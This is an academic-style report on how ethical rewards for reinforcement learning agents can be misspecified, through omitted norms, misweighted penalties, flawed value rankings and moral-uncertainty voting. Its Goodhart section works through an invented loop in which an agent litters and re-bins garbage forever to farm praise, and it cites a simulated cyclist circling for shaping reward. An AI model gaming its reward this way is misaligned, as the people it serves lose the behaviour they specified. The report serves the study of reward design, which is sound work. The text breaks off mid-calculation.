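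**Without the praise for the bin**, the Regimented and Ethical policies have the same ethical value, so the weight does not affect the gap between their scores. The Regimented policy leads by 0.84 because it is faster. A policy outside the table that never hits anyone and never uses the bin might score higher still, but the Ethical policy cannot be the best. This is a misspecification if the people who live on the street object to litter. In that case, the agent will leave garbage on their street on about half of its journeys, even though it has been proved to behave ethically.

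Without either part, every policy has an ethical value of zero. No norms are listed, so no policy violates one, and every policy collects the maximum evaluative reward, which is zero. All policies therefore count as ethical, and the existence condition holds. The ethical-optimal policy is the fastest one, which hits the bystander, and the embedding theorem's guarantee applies to it. This happens even if the designers left the evaluation of −1 for hitting in place, because the formula turns it into zero.

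In this tiny game, the designers would probably notice the omission, because the algorithm looks for the second-highest ethical value and there is only one. But if a moral value has twenty norms and the designers forget the two that protect bystanders, the other eighteen still produce differences between policies, so the algorithm returns an ordinary-looking weight.

### Norms about more than one moment

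Designers may want to include a norm that the reward cannot express. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which studies how agents learn norms from a community, gives the example "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps." Whether an agent has broken this norm depends on its history over many steps, but the penalties in an ethical reward depend only on one state and one action.

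The closest norm in the framework is a plain obligation to pay, which penalises the agent at every step where it could pay but does not. This is stricter because it requires immediate payment. To express the 30-step deadline, designers have to add a counter to the state description with 31 values, one for "nothing owed" and one for each number of steps left from 30 down to 1. Each further promise of this kind multiplies the number of states by 31 again. Four promises multiply it by 923,521, more than the total number of states in the grid world on which the algorithm ran for almost five hours.

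In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on states and actions. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal, with every other policy worse. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, and the only unacceptable policy chooses the second action in both states.

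A moral version might involve an agent that passes two elderly neighbours every morning and has a duty to help at least one of them with the shopping, so it may help both, only the first, or only the second. For all three policies to be optimal, the agent must lose no reward by skipping the first neighbour and none by skipping the second. It then loses none by skipping both, so the one policy that violates the duty is optimal too. Designers can avoid this by giving a small reward for each act of help. All three acceptable policies then earn more than the unacceptable one, but helping both neighbours earns more than helping one, so the agent will do more than its duty requires. Alternatively, designers can add to the state whether the agent has already helped somebody that morning. Abel and colleagues note that much depends on describing the states appropriately, and they provide algorithms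 that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does.

A better memory does not solve every problem of this kind. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine instructions about what an agent could do rather than what it does, such as that it should always be able to return to where it started. Many safety norms have this form, such as never getting into a position where one cannot stop in time. They prove that ordinary rewards typically cannot express such instructions. In a fully known model, designers could work out which states allow a return and penalise all the others, but they would have to do this again whenever the environment changed. The paper also shows that rewards cannot express most forms of caution about risk. People may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, but an agent that maximises an average will take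 the gamble because it averages 5.5.

Skalse and Abate mostly ask whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, because real learners often end up with a policy that is not optimal. However, a suitable reward always exists when the goal is only to make one particular policy optimal and that policy depends only on the current state and involves no chance. So designers who know exactly what the agent should do in every state can always write a reward for it, but they have no need for the agent to learn.

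Duties to repair a past wrong raise a further difficulty. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations because they apply only once someone has violated another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) illustrates them with an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to order more medicine. A reward can handle this case because an empty cabinet is part of the state. In the paper's experiment, a simulated drone that drifted off course towards a playground acquired an obligation to go back and try again, and its position likewise showed the error. But if an agent breaks a confidence, the state may not record the breach, and then no reward can be designed to make the agent apologise for it.

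Under the 2022 theorems, designers have little reason to include duties to repair violations. An ethical policy never violates a listed norm, so these duties never come into force, and leaving them out does not change which policy is best. They still matter to people who encounter the agent while it is learning or after it has learned imperfectly.

Some researchers conclude that norms should not be part of a reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home care robot that must remind an elderly person to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but it omits several norms. Breakfast should follow the shower on most days, the medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let the person linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas keep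 the reward for the task and state the norms separately in a logic that can describe sequences and probabilities. Their algorithm looks for the best policy among those that satisfy the norms.

This removes some of the limits on what designers can express, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. Someone also still has to remember to include fasting days in the specification.

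### Proxies that leave out part of what people value

In the civility game, a designer could omit only two things. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the effects of omissions more generally. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute reduces another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A robot receives a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

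Their first theorem says that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the process has converged and a missing attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover. This would increase the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

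The main example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. No level can fall below zero, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each level at 5. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, the system will end up with about 7.07 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1.

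The second theorem gives conditions under which such losses have no limit. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact. If this holds and some missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually reduce people's utility to any given level or below, however low that level is. This applies to every proxy that leaves something out and every method of optimisation.

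The civility game does not exactly fit the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which neglecting an attribute always frees resources for something else. When the designers forget both parts of civility, the learner hits its neighbour with garbage only when the neighbour happens to be in the way, since seeking people out would waste time. The neighbour's safety therefore does not fall to the minimum. Where neglect brings no benefit, an omission does less harm than one would expect from their theorems.

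Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds their condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not show that anything will get worse. In Neth's example, a world has levels of happiness and beauty, and the proxy covers only happiness. Optimising the proxy leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, and the condition holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility with a limit on how bad things can get. With a fixed list of norms and a discount factor below 1, the total penalty cannot fall below a certain number, so the intended ethical value has such a limit and the second theorem does not cover it.

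Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if at least one missing attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply to a street, where people can walk to work without anyone throwing things at them before the robot arrives. If their safety fell to its minimum, no improvement in the robot's travel time would make up for it. Like the original theorems, the result concerns the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the damage begins.

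Neth also objects that omission is only one way to simplify what people value. A proxy can cover every attribute but weight them wrongly, as in Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, or it can measure something that is only correlated with what people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another error, in which the reward gives slight credit for an intermediate step as well as for the goal. In its main example, the agent reaches that step and stays there, much like the learner in the civility game that stood in the street to collect a mistaken bonus for waiting. A reward that included every norm could still have any of these errors.

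### How contracts cope with gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare reward functions with contracts, which economists and lawyers regard as almost always incomplete. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Contract writers cannot foresee everything, it would cost too much to write down everything they can foresee, and some things cannot be described clearly enough for a court to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

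Contracts nevertheless work reasonably well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take up an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably also feel ashamed. Law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and both parties know this when they sign.

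A court or a sense of decency can fill a gap in a contract, but nothing comparable fills a gap in an ethical reward, which assigns zero to whatever it omits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward. They want machines that can learn to predict what a community would condemn, because they consider copying a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract.

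Economists have also found that strong incentives for part of a job can damage the rest of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's argument for paying teachers a fixed salary. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, when designers cannot reward everything that matters, it may be better to use weaker rewards for the things they can measure.

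Ethical embedding lets the listed norms and praiseworthy acts override the task entirely, so an agent may violate an omitted norm to gain ethical reward as well as individual reward. Suppose the quickest way to the bin is through a neighbour's flower bed, and nobody has listed a norm against trampling flowers. A bonus that arrives sooner is worth more after discounting, so the agent that collects the most evaluative reward goes through the flowers, and a detour around them would not count as ethical under the definition.

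### Forbidding whatever is not listed

Designers could instead penalise every act they have not listed as permitted. This would fix the deletions that leave the neighbour unprotected. Nobody would list hitting people as permitted, so hitting would be penalised even without a norm against it.

The designers would then have to list every harmless act, and they can forget those too. Suppose they permit standing still, throwing the garbage aside and using the bin, but forget to permit walking. If the reward still includes praise for using the bin, no policy can earn that praise without violations. The existence condition fails, and designers who check it will discover their mistake. If there is no praise, the ethical-optimal policy is to stand in the street forever. A robot that does nothing is usually safer than one that hits people, and its designers will soon notice the problem. But if nobody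 thought to permit a care robot to call an ambulance, the omission could go unnoticed until someone needs one.

Forbidding unlisted actions by default also fails if the listed actions are too coarse, since permission for "throwing the garbage" covers throwing it at the neighbour. Nor does the default enforce obligations missing from the specification. It lets an agent walk past an injured person without helping, because walking is a listed action.

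### Penalising side effects

Another option is to penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in principle. If the agent keeps every missing attribute exactly as it was, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain for people. They add that it is hard to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone.

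In practice, designers would penalise changes in general, including good ones. With a penalty of 1 for every object moved, taking the garbage to the bin would earn 1 and lose 1, for an ethical reward of 0, the same as standing in front of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the vase example to show that how much a change matters depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, but the patients care a great deal if it is sacred and they believe that breaking it would anger the gods. To penalise the right changes, the designers have to list which changes matter, as they did before. Like a forbidding default, a penalty on side effects also allows the agent to neglect people, because it can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

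### Revising the list

Designers could accept that their list of norms is incomplete and add to it as they discover gaps. Many researchers see no alternative. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) says that in any non-trivial human setting, it is infeasible to give an agent all the relevant norms in advance, and recommends that agents be able to learn a new norm from a single spoken or written instruction. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that people often have to write explicit norms by hand, and that finding their exceptions can be even harder. Contracts offer a precedent, since the parties sometimes leave a matter open on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more.

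Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version in which a person checks on the robot at regular intervals and either gives it a new proxy or switches it off. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They get better results by assuming the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from the missing attributes only what it can use for the others. The person can then secure steady improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, as long as the robot does not change the world too quickly between checks. If the robot also holds the missing attributes constant, and the person chooses the attributes that matter most and least each time, the process leads to the best possible state.

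Neth replies that this assumes too much. To choose the right attributes, the person must be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to overall value, and people use proxies because they cannot do this. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule still requires people to tell whether things are getting worse, which can be difficult when the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. It also requires the agent to let people switch it off.

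To revise an ethical reward, the designers add the missing norm, repeat the embedding and retrain the agent. The new proof covers only the norms on the new list, so it cannot reveal another forgotten one. Somebody has to see the agent do something wrong, which is easy if it throws garbage at people but much harder if it breaks a promise that only one person remembers. Unless the designers catch the problem in a simulation, they find out only after the agent has done it. They might accept this if the result is some litter on the street, but hardly if it is an injured neighbour.

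## Misweighted violations

Designers who remember every norm can still misjudge how serious each violation is. Under the formulas of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent loses one point for killing somebody, the same as for parking on the pavement. This equal weighting has no effect on which policies count as ethical, as long as the existence condition holds.

### When severity makes no difference

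Suppose the designers replace the penalty of 1 with any other amounts above zero, such as 100 for killing and 0.01 for bad parking. The ethical policies stay the same, and they are still exactly the policies that maximise the ethical reward. The proof takes three steps:

1. No penalty adds to an agent's reward. The normative value of a policy is therefore zero if the policy never violates a norm and below zero if it ever does, whatever the size of the penalties.
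2. The evaluative component has not changed. So the policies that never violate a norm and also collect the most praise are the same as before, and by the existence condition there is at least one.
3. The ethical value of such a policy is zero plus the highest possible evaluative value. Every other policy falls short of this total, because it either loses something to penalties or collects less praise.

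The individual reward has not changed either, so the ethical-optimal policies also stay the same. Designers therefore only have to get the list right. They do not have to settle how much worse killing is than bad parking, which people might never agree on.

The result does not extend to misweighted praise. Suppose the agent in the Public Civility Game has time either to take the garbage to the bin or to help a neighbour with a heavy suitcase. If the designers rate using the bin at 1 and helping at 0.9, but people would rate them the other way round, the agent takes the garbage to the bin and doesn't help the neighbour. No norm prohibits this, and the behaviour still satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

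### Severity and the ethical weight

The size of the penalties does affect the ethical weight. If the designers of the civility game set the penalty for hitting at a tenth of its proper size, the normative value of the Unethical policy rises from −0.5 to −0.05. This policy then ties with the Ethical one at

w = (4.67 − 0.59) / (0.24 + 0.05) = 4.08 / 0.29 ≈ 14.1

With the full penalty, any weight above 7 was enough. The new figure is a lower bound, like the 17 calculated for the missing norm. Designers who rerun the embedding will find a sufficient weight, and the agent will use the bin as before. If they keep the old weight of 7.1, the Unethical policy scores about 4.3 and the Ethical policy about 2.3, so the agent throws garbage without regard for its neighbour.

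Penalties that are too high do no harm in this game. If the penalty for hitting is ten points, the required weight is still 7, because it comes from comparing the Regimented and Ethical policies, and neither involves hitting anybody.

A penalty that is too low also changes which policy comes second. The table gives the combined scores at a weight slightly above the tie point in each case.

| Penalty for hitting | Ethical weight | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
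|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.12 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 | 3.96 | 3.13 | 4.00 |

The Ethical policy scores highest in both rows, but an agent that learns imperfectly may settle on a policy that scores almost as well. With the full penalty, the second-best policy is the Regimented one, which leaves some litter behind, but with the reduced penalty it is the one that hits people. Large neural networks often miss the optimum, so designers who use them have a reason to care about severity even where it makes no difference to the theorem.

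### When every option violates a norm

The invariance result assumes that some policy violates no norm. If no such policy exists, the theorems do not apply, but the algorithm may still return a weight. The agent will then maximise the sum of the penalties and bonuses.

A delivery van whose brakes have failed can either hit a pedestrian, which violates one norm, or cross a solid line and damage a parked car, which violates two. If every violation carries the same penalty, the van hits the pedestrian, because one grave violation is penalised less than two minor ones.

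The evaluation of a praiseworthy act never exceeds 1 and every violation subtracts 1, so an act with the highest rating exactly cancels any one violation. Taking garbage to the bin therefore offsets running somebody over, and saving a life is not enough to offset two parking offences. Later violations also count for less. At the civility game's discount factor of 0.7, a violation two steps away carries a penalty of only 0.49, so the agent prefers killing somebody in two steps to parking badly now.

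The 2023 version of the framework ranks values and needs no existence condition, so its guarantee covers cases like the van's. It separates safety from comfort, but the reward for a single value can still misrepresent how severe a violation is. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the framework with a simulated car that loses 10 points of safety for hitting a pedestrian, whichever of its two speeds it is travelling at.

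Designers could give worse violations larger penalties, but Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) object in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that this is not enough. If the penalty is 10 points for an injury and 100 for a death, ten injuries count the same as one death, which they say does not match intuition. Changing the penalties only changes how many injuries equal a death.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) avoids exchange rates by placing values in priority levels. One of its methods counts how many values each plan satisfies at the top level and compares the next level only if there is a tie. If a person's life is on the top level, no number of parking offences on a lower level can outweigh a death. The same is true of serious injuries if they are one level down, and some people would find this as hard to accept as an exchange rate of ten injuries to one death.

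### The reason for excluding moral dilemmas

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave out moral dilemmas, citing Russell's argument that every option in a true dilemma has good arguments behind it. This is reasonable for true dilemmas, but the existence condition also excludes conflicts that have an obvious answer. In a standard case from moral philosophy that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you could save a drowning child. You ought to save the child, because the child's life outweighs the promise. The promise still counts for something, which is why you would feel you owe your friend an apology. But nobody has a good argument for going to dinner, so Russell's reasoning does not apply.

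The framework could represent this case with one norm that obliges the agent to keep the appointment and another that obliges it to rescue people in danger. The norms do not contradict each other, because an agent can comply with both on most evenings, but on this evening it has to violate one. If each choice loses the agent one point and neither earns praise, the two have the same ethical reward. The individual reward then breaks the tie, so an agent that earns points for punctuality will go to dinner rather than attempt the rescue.

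Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) write in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* that classical moral dilemmas seldom occur in everyday traffic, but trade-offs between values are common. They define a value conflict as a situation in which every available option compromises some relevant value. In one of their examples, a vehicle that has to swerve must either risk hitting a pet or damage itself. In another, a truck slows down to let a second truck overtake, although this delays its own delivery and no rule requires it.

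Designers can prevent the conflicts they have thought of by adding exceptions to the norms, so a defender of the framework could reply that they wrote this norm badly. With an exception for when somebody's life is in danger, the agent can miss the appointment and save the child without violating anything, and the theorems apply again. But the designers then have to weigh the norms against each other by hand, and a list of 20 norms has 190 pairs that could conflict. Some systems ask people instead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes one called LAJIMA, which sorts ethical dilemmas into categories and consults its users when it meets an unfamiliar category.

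### Values in the wrong order

A strict ranking settles conflicts between values in advance, but the ranking can be wrong. The four-action example in the 2023 paper shows how much depends on the ranking. The paper numbers its values without naming them, so this report calls value 1 comfort, value 2 achievement and value 3 safety.

| Action | Comfort (1) | Achievement (2) | Safety (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
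| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The paper's ranking of 3, 1, 2 puts safety first, so the agent chooses a₃ and gets the rewards (4, 3, 8). If the designers use the order 1, 2, 3 instead, a₁ and a₄ tie on comfort, and the agent chooses a₁ for its higher achievement reward. It then gets (5, 4, −1), gaining one point each of comfort and achievement but losing nine points of safety.

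The embedding theorem also applies when the order is wrong. With weights of 2 for comfort, 1 for achievement and 0.3 for safety, a₁ scores 13.7, a₄ scores 13.6 and a₃ scores 13.4, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum chooses the unsafe action, a₁. But if the designers only swap comfort and achievement and leave safety on top, the agent still chooses a₃.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take the ranking as given and describe it as the value system that a human society shares. They note that bioethicists regard four principles (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) as equally important at first sight, and often rank them only for a particular application. Knoks and Slavkovik object to any fixed ranking. In the case of the drowning child, welfare matters more than a promise, but philosophers generally accept that the promise can matter more in other situations. For example,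 it would be wrong to break a solemn promise to spare somebody a scratch. If Knoks and Slavkovik are right, every fixed order of these two values is a misspecification in some situation.

Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise the place of achievement in the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that the end does not justify the means, but they require only that at least one value rank above achievement, so the agent's task can override every moral value ranked below achievement. In Knoks and Slavkovik's view, achievement is not a moral value and belongs at the bottom.

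Engineers already define the conditions under which an automated vehicle may operate, such as certain roads or weather. Rakow and colleagues propose also limiting its moral autonomy, so that it follows a particular ranking in some situations and hands control to somebody else in others. To find out where a ranking fails, they would simulate conflicts and discuss them with the people affected. Cyclists, for example, might report that a vehicle passing at a legal distance still intimidates them, and that spray and noise make it worse.

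### Violations in the worst episodes

A policy's value is an average, so it can hide how violations are distributed. An agent that commits one violation on every journey has the same undiscounted average as one that commits none on nine journeys and ten on the tenth, but people on the street may well prefer the first agent.

This cannot happen with an ethical policy as the 2022 paper defines it. Such a policy has a normative value of zero, and since penalties are never positive, the average can be zero only if no journey contains a violation. Good episodes can offset bad ones only if some violation is unavoidable or the agent has not learned an optimal policy.

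Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this problem in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and explores. They compared four ways of training an agent to obey a rule:

- a fixed penalty for each violation, which in some versions also ends the game after the first or fourth violation;
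- a weighted sum of the game score and the ethical penalty, as in ethical embedding, with five different weights;
- a limit on the average number of violations per episode, where the training procedure raises or lowers the penalty until the average meets the limit (known as a Lagrangian method);
- a budget for each episode, where the game score counts only while the violations in that episode stay within the budget.

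The last method needs some memory because the agent must see its running totals for the episode. At each step, its reward is the change in the value of those totals. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the value of the whole episode, so a clean episode cannot offset a bad one.

Singh and colleagues carried out 183 training runs of a billion steps each. In the main test, a violation was killing a harmless creature such as a cow or a snail. Killing was an easy way to get food, but the agent could also farm. Without ethical training, the agent scored about 37 and killed at least one creature in 95% of episodes. Agents that almost never killed scored about 31, regardless of training method. Singh and colleagues could not distinguish the four methods on a plot of average score against average violations.

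Singh and colleagues compared an agent with a budget of one violation per episode to the closest-scoring agents from two other methods. The differences appeared in the worst episodes.

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
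| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The worst episodes of the agent with the weighted sum look much worse than those of the agent with the budget, but one would expect them to be worse because it had more violations on average, about 3.0 per thousand steps against 1.7. It also had a higher score. The agent with the limit on the average is a better match, with 1.6 violations per thousand steps, and the difference between its worst episodes and those of the agent with the budget is small.

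The difference was larger in a second test, where each unit of wood the agent cut beyond eight per episode was a violation. At similar scores, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the budget and 3.73 with the limit on the average. However, one training run in this test collapsed, and Singh and colleagues used only three runs for each setting.

A budget for each episode does not correct misjudged severity, because a cow counts the same as a snail. Singh and colleagues also chose the size of the budget by hand. They tried fitting the value of an episode to examples they had ranked by their own rule as well. In a third test, about killing distant enemies, no example contained more than one violation. The fitted function then rated some episodes with three violations (−21.9) above otherwise equal episodes with one violation (−26.2).

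### Voting between moral theories

Penalties, rankings and budgets all require designers to commit to one view of how much each wrong matters. Designers who are unsure could instead let the agent take several views into account. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give the agent several moral theories, each with its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the designers assign to the theory being right.

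The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's reward by the theory's credence and add the results. But the result depends on the units each theory uses. If one theory measures harm in units a million times smaller than another, its numbers are a million times larger and it will dominate. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology have a common unit. They propose that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, and they test two voting systems meant to achieve this.

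In the first, Nash voting, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode, and learns to use it to its own advantage. In the second, variance voting, the system calculates each theory's votes directly from the values the theory assigns to the actions. It subtracts the average of those values and divides by a measure of their spread, so a theory does not get larger votes just because its values are larger.

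Ecoffet and Lehman tried both on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and the agent can intervene at a cost to others. One version has three options. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and objects more strongly to pushing somebody than to diverting the trolley. With five people on the main track, the values are:

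| Option | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, since neither theory ranks it last. In Nash voting it never won, apart from small irregularities in training. Each theory used its whole voting budget on the option it ranked highest, so the top choice of the theory with the higher credence won, however small the difference in credence. In variance voting, diverting wins if the credences are close. If this is the only decision the agent ever faces, then with the numbers in the table, diverting wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

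Nash voting can also be insensitive to the stakes of a decision. In the trolley problem, where the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or do nothing, the number of people on the main track did not affect the result. It did affect the result when the agent faced two such decisions in a row and had to save votes for the second.

Variance voting has a different fault. Adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which the utilitarian theory rates at −300 and the deontological one at −10. Neither theory favours it, but it widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes small by comparison. In a version with a single decision and ten people on the main track, diverting the trolley requires a credence in utilitarianism of just over 50%, or about 77% when the doomsday action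 is available. Ecoffet and Lehman connect such faults to Arrow's theorem that no voting system of this type can have all of a short list of desirable properties.

Voting corrects only for the overall scale of a theory's rewards. Dividing by the spread makes it irrelevant whether a theory measures harm in ones or in millions, but it does not correct a theory that counts a bruise the same as a death, because the relative sizes of its penalties stay the same. The designers also have to choose the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman keep these fixed during an episode, although their agents can adapt to new credences without retraining. They tested the method only in small grid worlds, where Nash voting was often unstable.

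Kolker and colleagues handle the same uncertainty differently. Their agent considers each possible outcome of a policy and checks, for each ethical theory, whether it would have reason for regret. It would if another policy could have led to a better outcome and was expected to do better when the agent chose. For example, a company that researches a life-saving drug and fails has nothing to regret, because taking the risk was right, but it would have reason for regret if it had made beauty products instead. The agent picks the policy with the least regret, weighted by probability, so it can still choose when every option gives some reason for regret. It compares outcomes only by each theory's own standard, so the theories need no common unit.

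Kolker and colleagues tested this on a story about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die. When the researchers ranked the theories so that concern for Carla came first, the agent chose a plan with no expected harm to her. When they put Hal's own interest first, or ranked the two equally, it chose a plan that was better for Hal but put Carla at some risk.

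## Goodhart effects on the ethical signal

An ethical reward can have a complete list of norms and well-judged penalties and still fail when an agent optimises it. This problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know a subject well usually get good marks, so marks are a fair measure of knowledge. But students who badly want good marks may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge.

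A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops agreeing with what it should measure because somebody optimises it. Karwowski and colleagues look for a pattern in which an agent's behaviour first improves by the true standard and then gets worse as the agent optimises the written reward harder. An omitted norm is a different kind of error, because the written reward never contained any information about it. With a Goodhart effect, the reward scores ordinary behaviour correctly, so designers who test it on such behaviour will find nothing wrong.

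### The litter-and-bin loop

Suppose that the learner in the Public Civility Game can take garbage back out of the bin. The published game has no such action, but everything else in this invented variant is the same.

In the published game, the agent can use the bin only when it has garbage in front of it. To use the bin a second time, it has to take the garbage out, drop it on the street and put it back. Dropping it is permitted, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prohibit throwing garbage only if it hits the other agent, who has walked on by then. If each of these acts takes one step, the agent can use the bin on every third step. Counting from the first use, it collects

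1 + 0.7³ + 0.7⁶ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.343) = 1.52

An agent that uses the bin once and then goes to work collects an evaluative reward of 1. An ethical policy has to collect the most evaluative reward possible, so only the agent that keeps littering and cleaning up counts as ethical. That agent never violates a listed norm, so the existence condition holds and both theorems apply.

The algorithm must now find a weight that keeps the agent in the loop. Suppose again that the agent receives nothing after it arrives. An agent that has just used the bin can arrive on the next step and collect 20. If it goes round the loop once more before arriving, it gets 4.67, the value of any journey with three steps on the road. The extra loop loses it 15.33 points and gains it a bonus of 0.49 times the weight, so the weight must exceed 15.33 / 0.49, or about 31.3.

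| Ethical weight | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|
| Below 5.2 | Clears its way without regard for the other agent |
| 5.2 to 7 | Never hits the other agent, but uses the bin on only about half of its journeys |
| 7 to 31.3 | Puts the garbage in the bin once and goes to work |
| Above 31.3 | Empties and refills the bin forever |

The agent's behaviour improves as the weight rises to 7 and worsens above 31.3, the pattern Karwowski and colleagues describe. The published weight of 7.1 would still produce good behaviour, but the algorithm cannot return it because the optimal policy at that weight is not ethical by the definition. More patient agents gain more from the loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns 33.7 instead of 1.

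The designers may have forgotten a norm against taking garbage out of the bin. If they add it, each round of the loop is penalised one point, and the loop's ethical value from the first use of the bin falls to 0.3 / 0.657, or 0.46, which makes using the bin once the better choice. But the loop still collects more praise than any other policy, and it now violates a norm. The existence condition therefore fails, because no policy both violates no norm and collects the most praise. The agent would probably behave well, but only the 2023 version of the framework would still cover it.

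The new norm also blocks only one way to earn extra praise. An agent could still knock over a neighbour's bag and tidy up the contents, or leave a gate open so that the wind brings in more garbage. The designers would have to anticipate and prohibit each of these behaviours.

### Potential-based shaping

Researchers saw loops like this one long before they wrote ethical rewards. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

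The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short road. The agent loses one point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds three points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns a net two points and a step back still loses one, so the agent gains a point each time it steps forward and back. If later rewards count in full, it can earn more than 100 points by repeating this without ever reaching the goal.

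Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the classic cure. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that goes back to an earlier state loses the extra reward it has gained since leaving it. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to a reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

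Now apply this to the bin. Let the potential be 1 while the garbage is in the bin and 0 otherwise. Putting the garbage in earns 0.7. Every step on which it stays there costs 0.3, and taking it out costs 1. If the designers keep counting after the agent has reached work, the totals are:

- for using the bin once, 0.7 − 0.3 × (0.7 + 0.49 + …) = 0;
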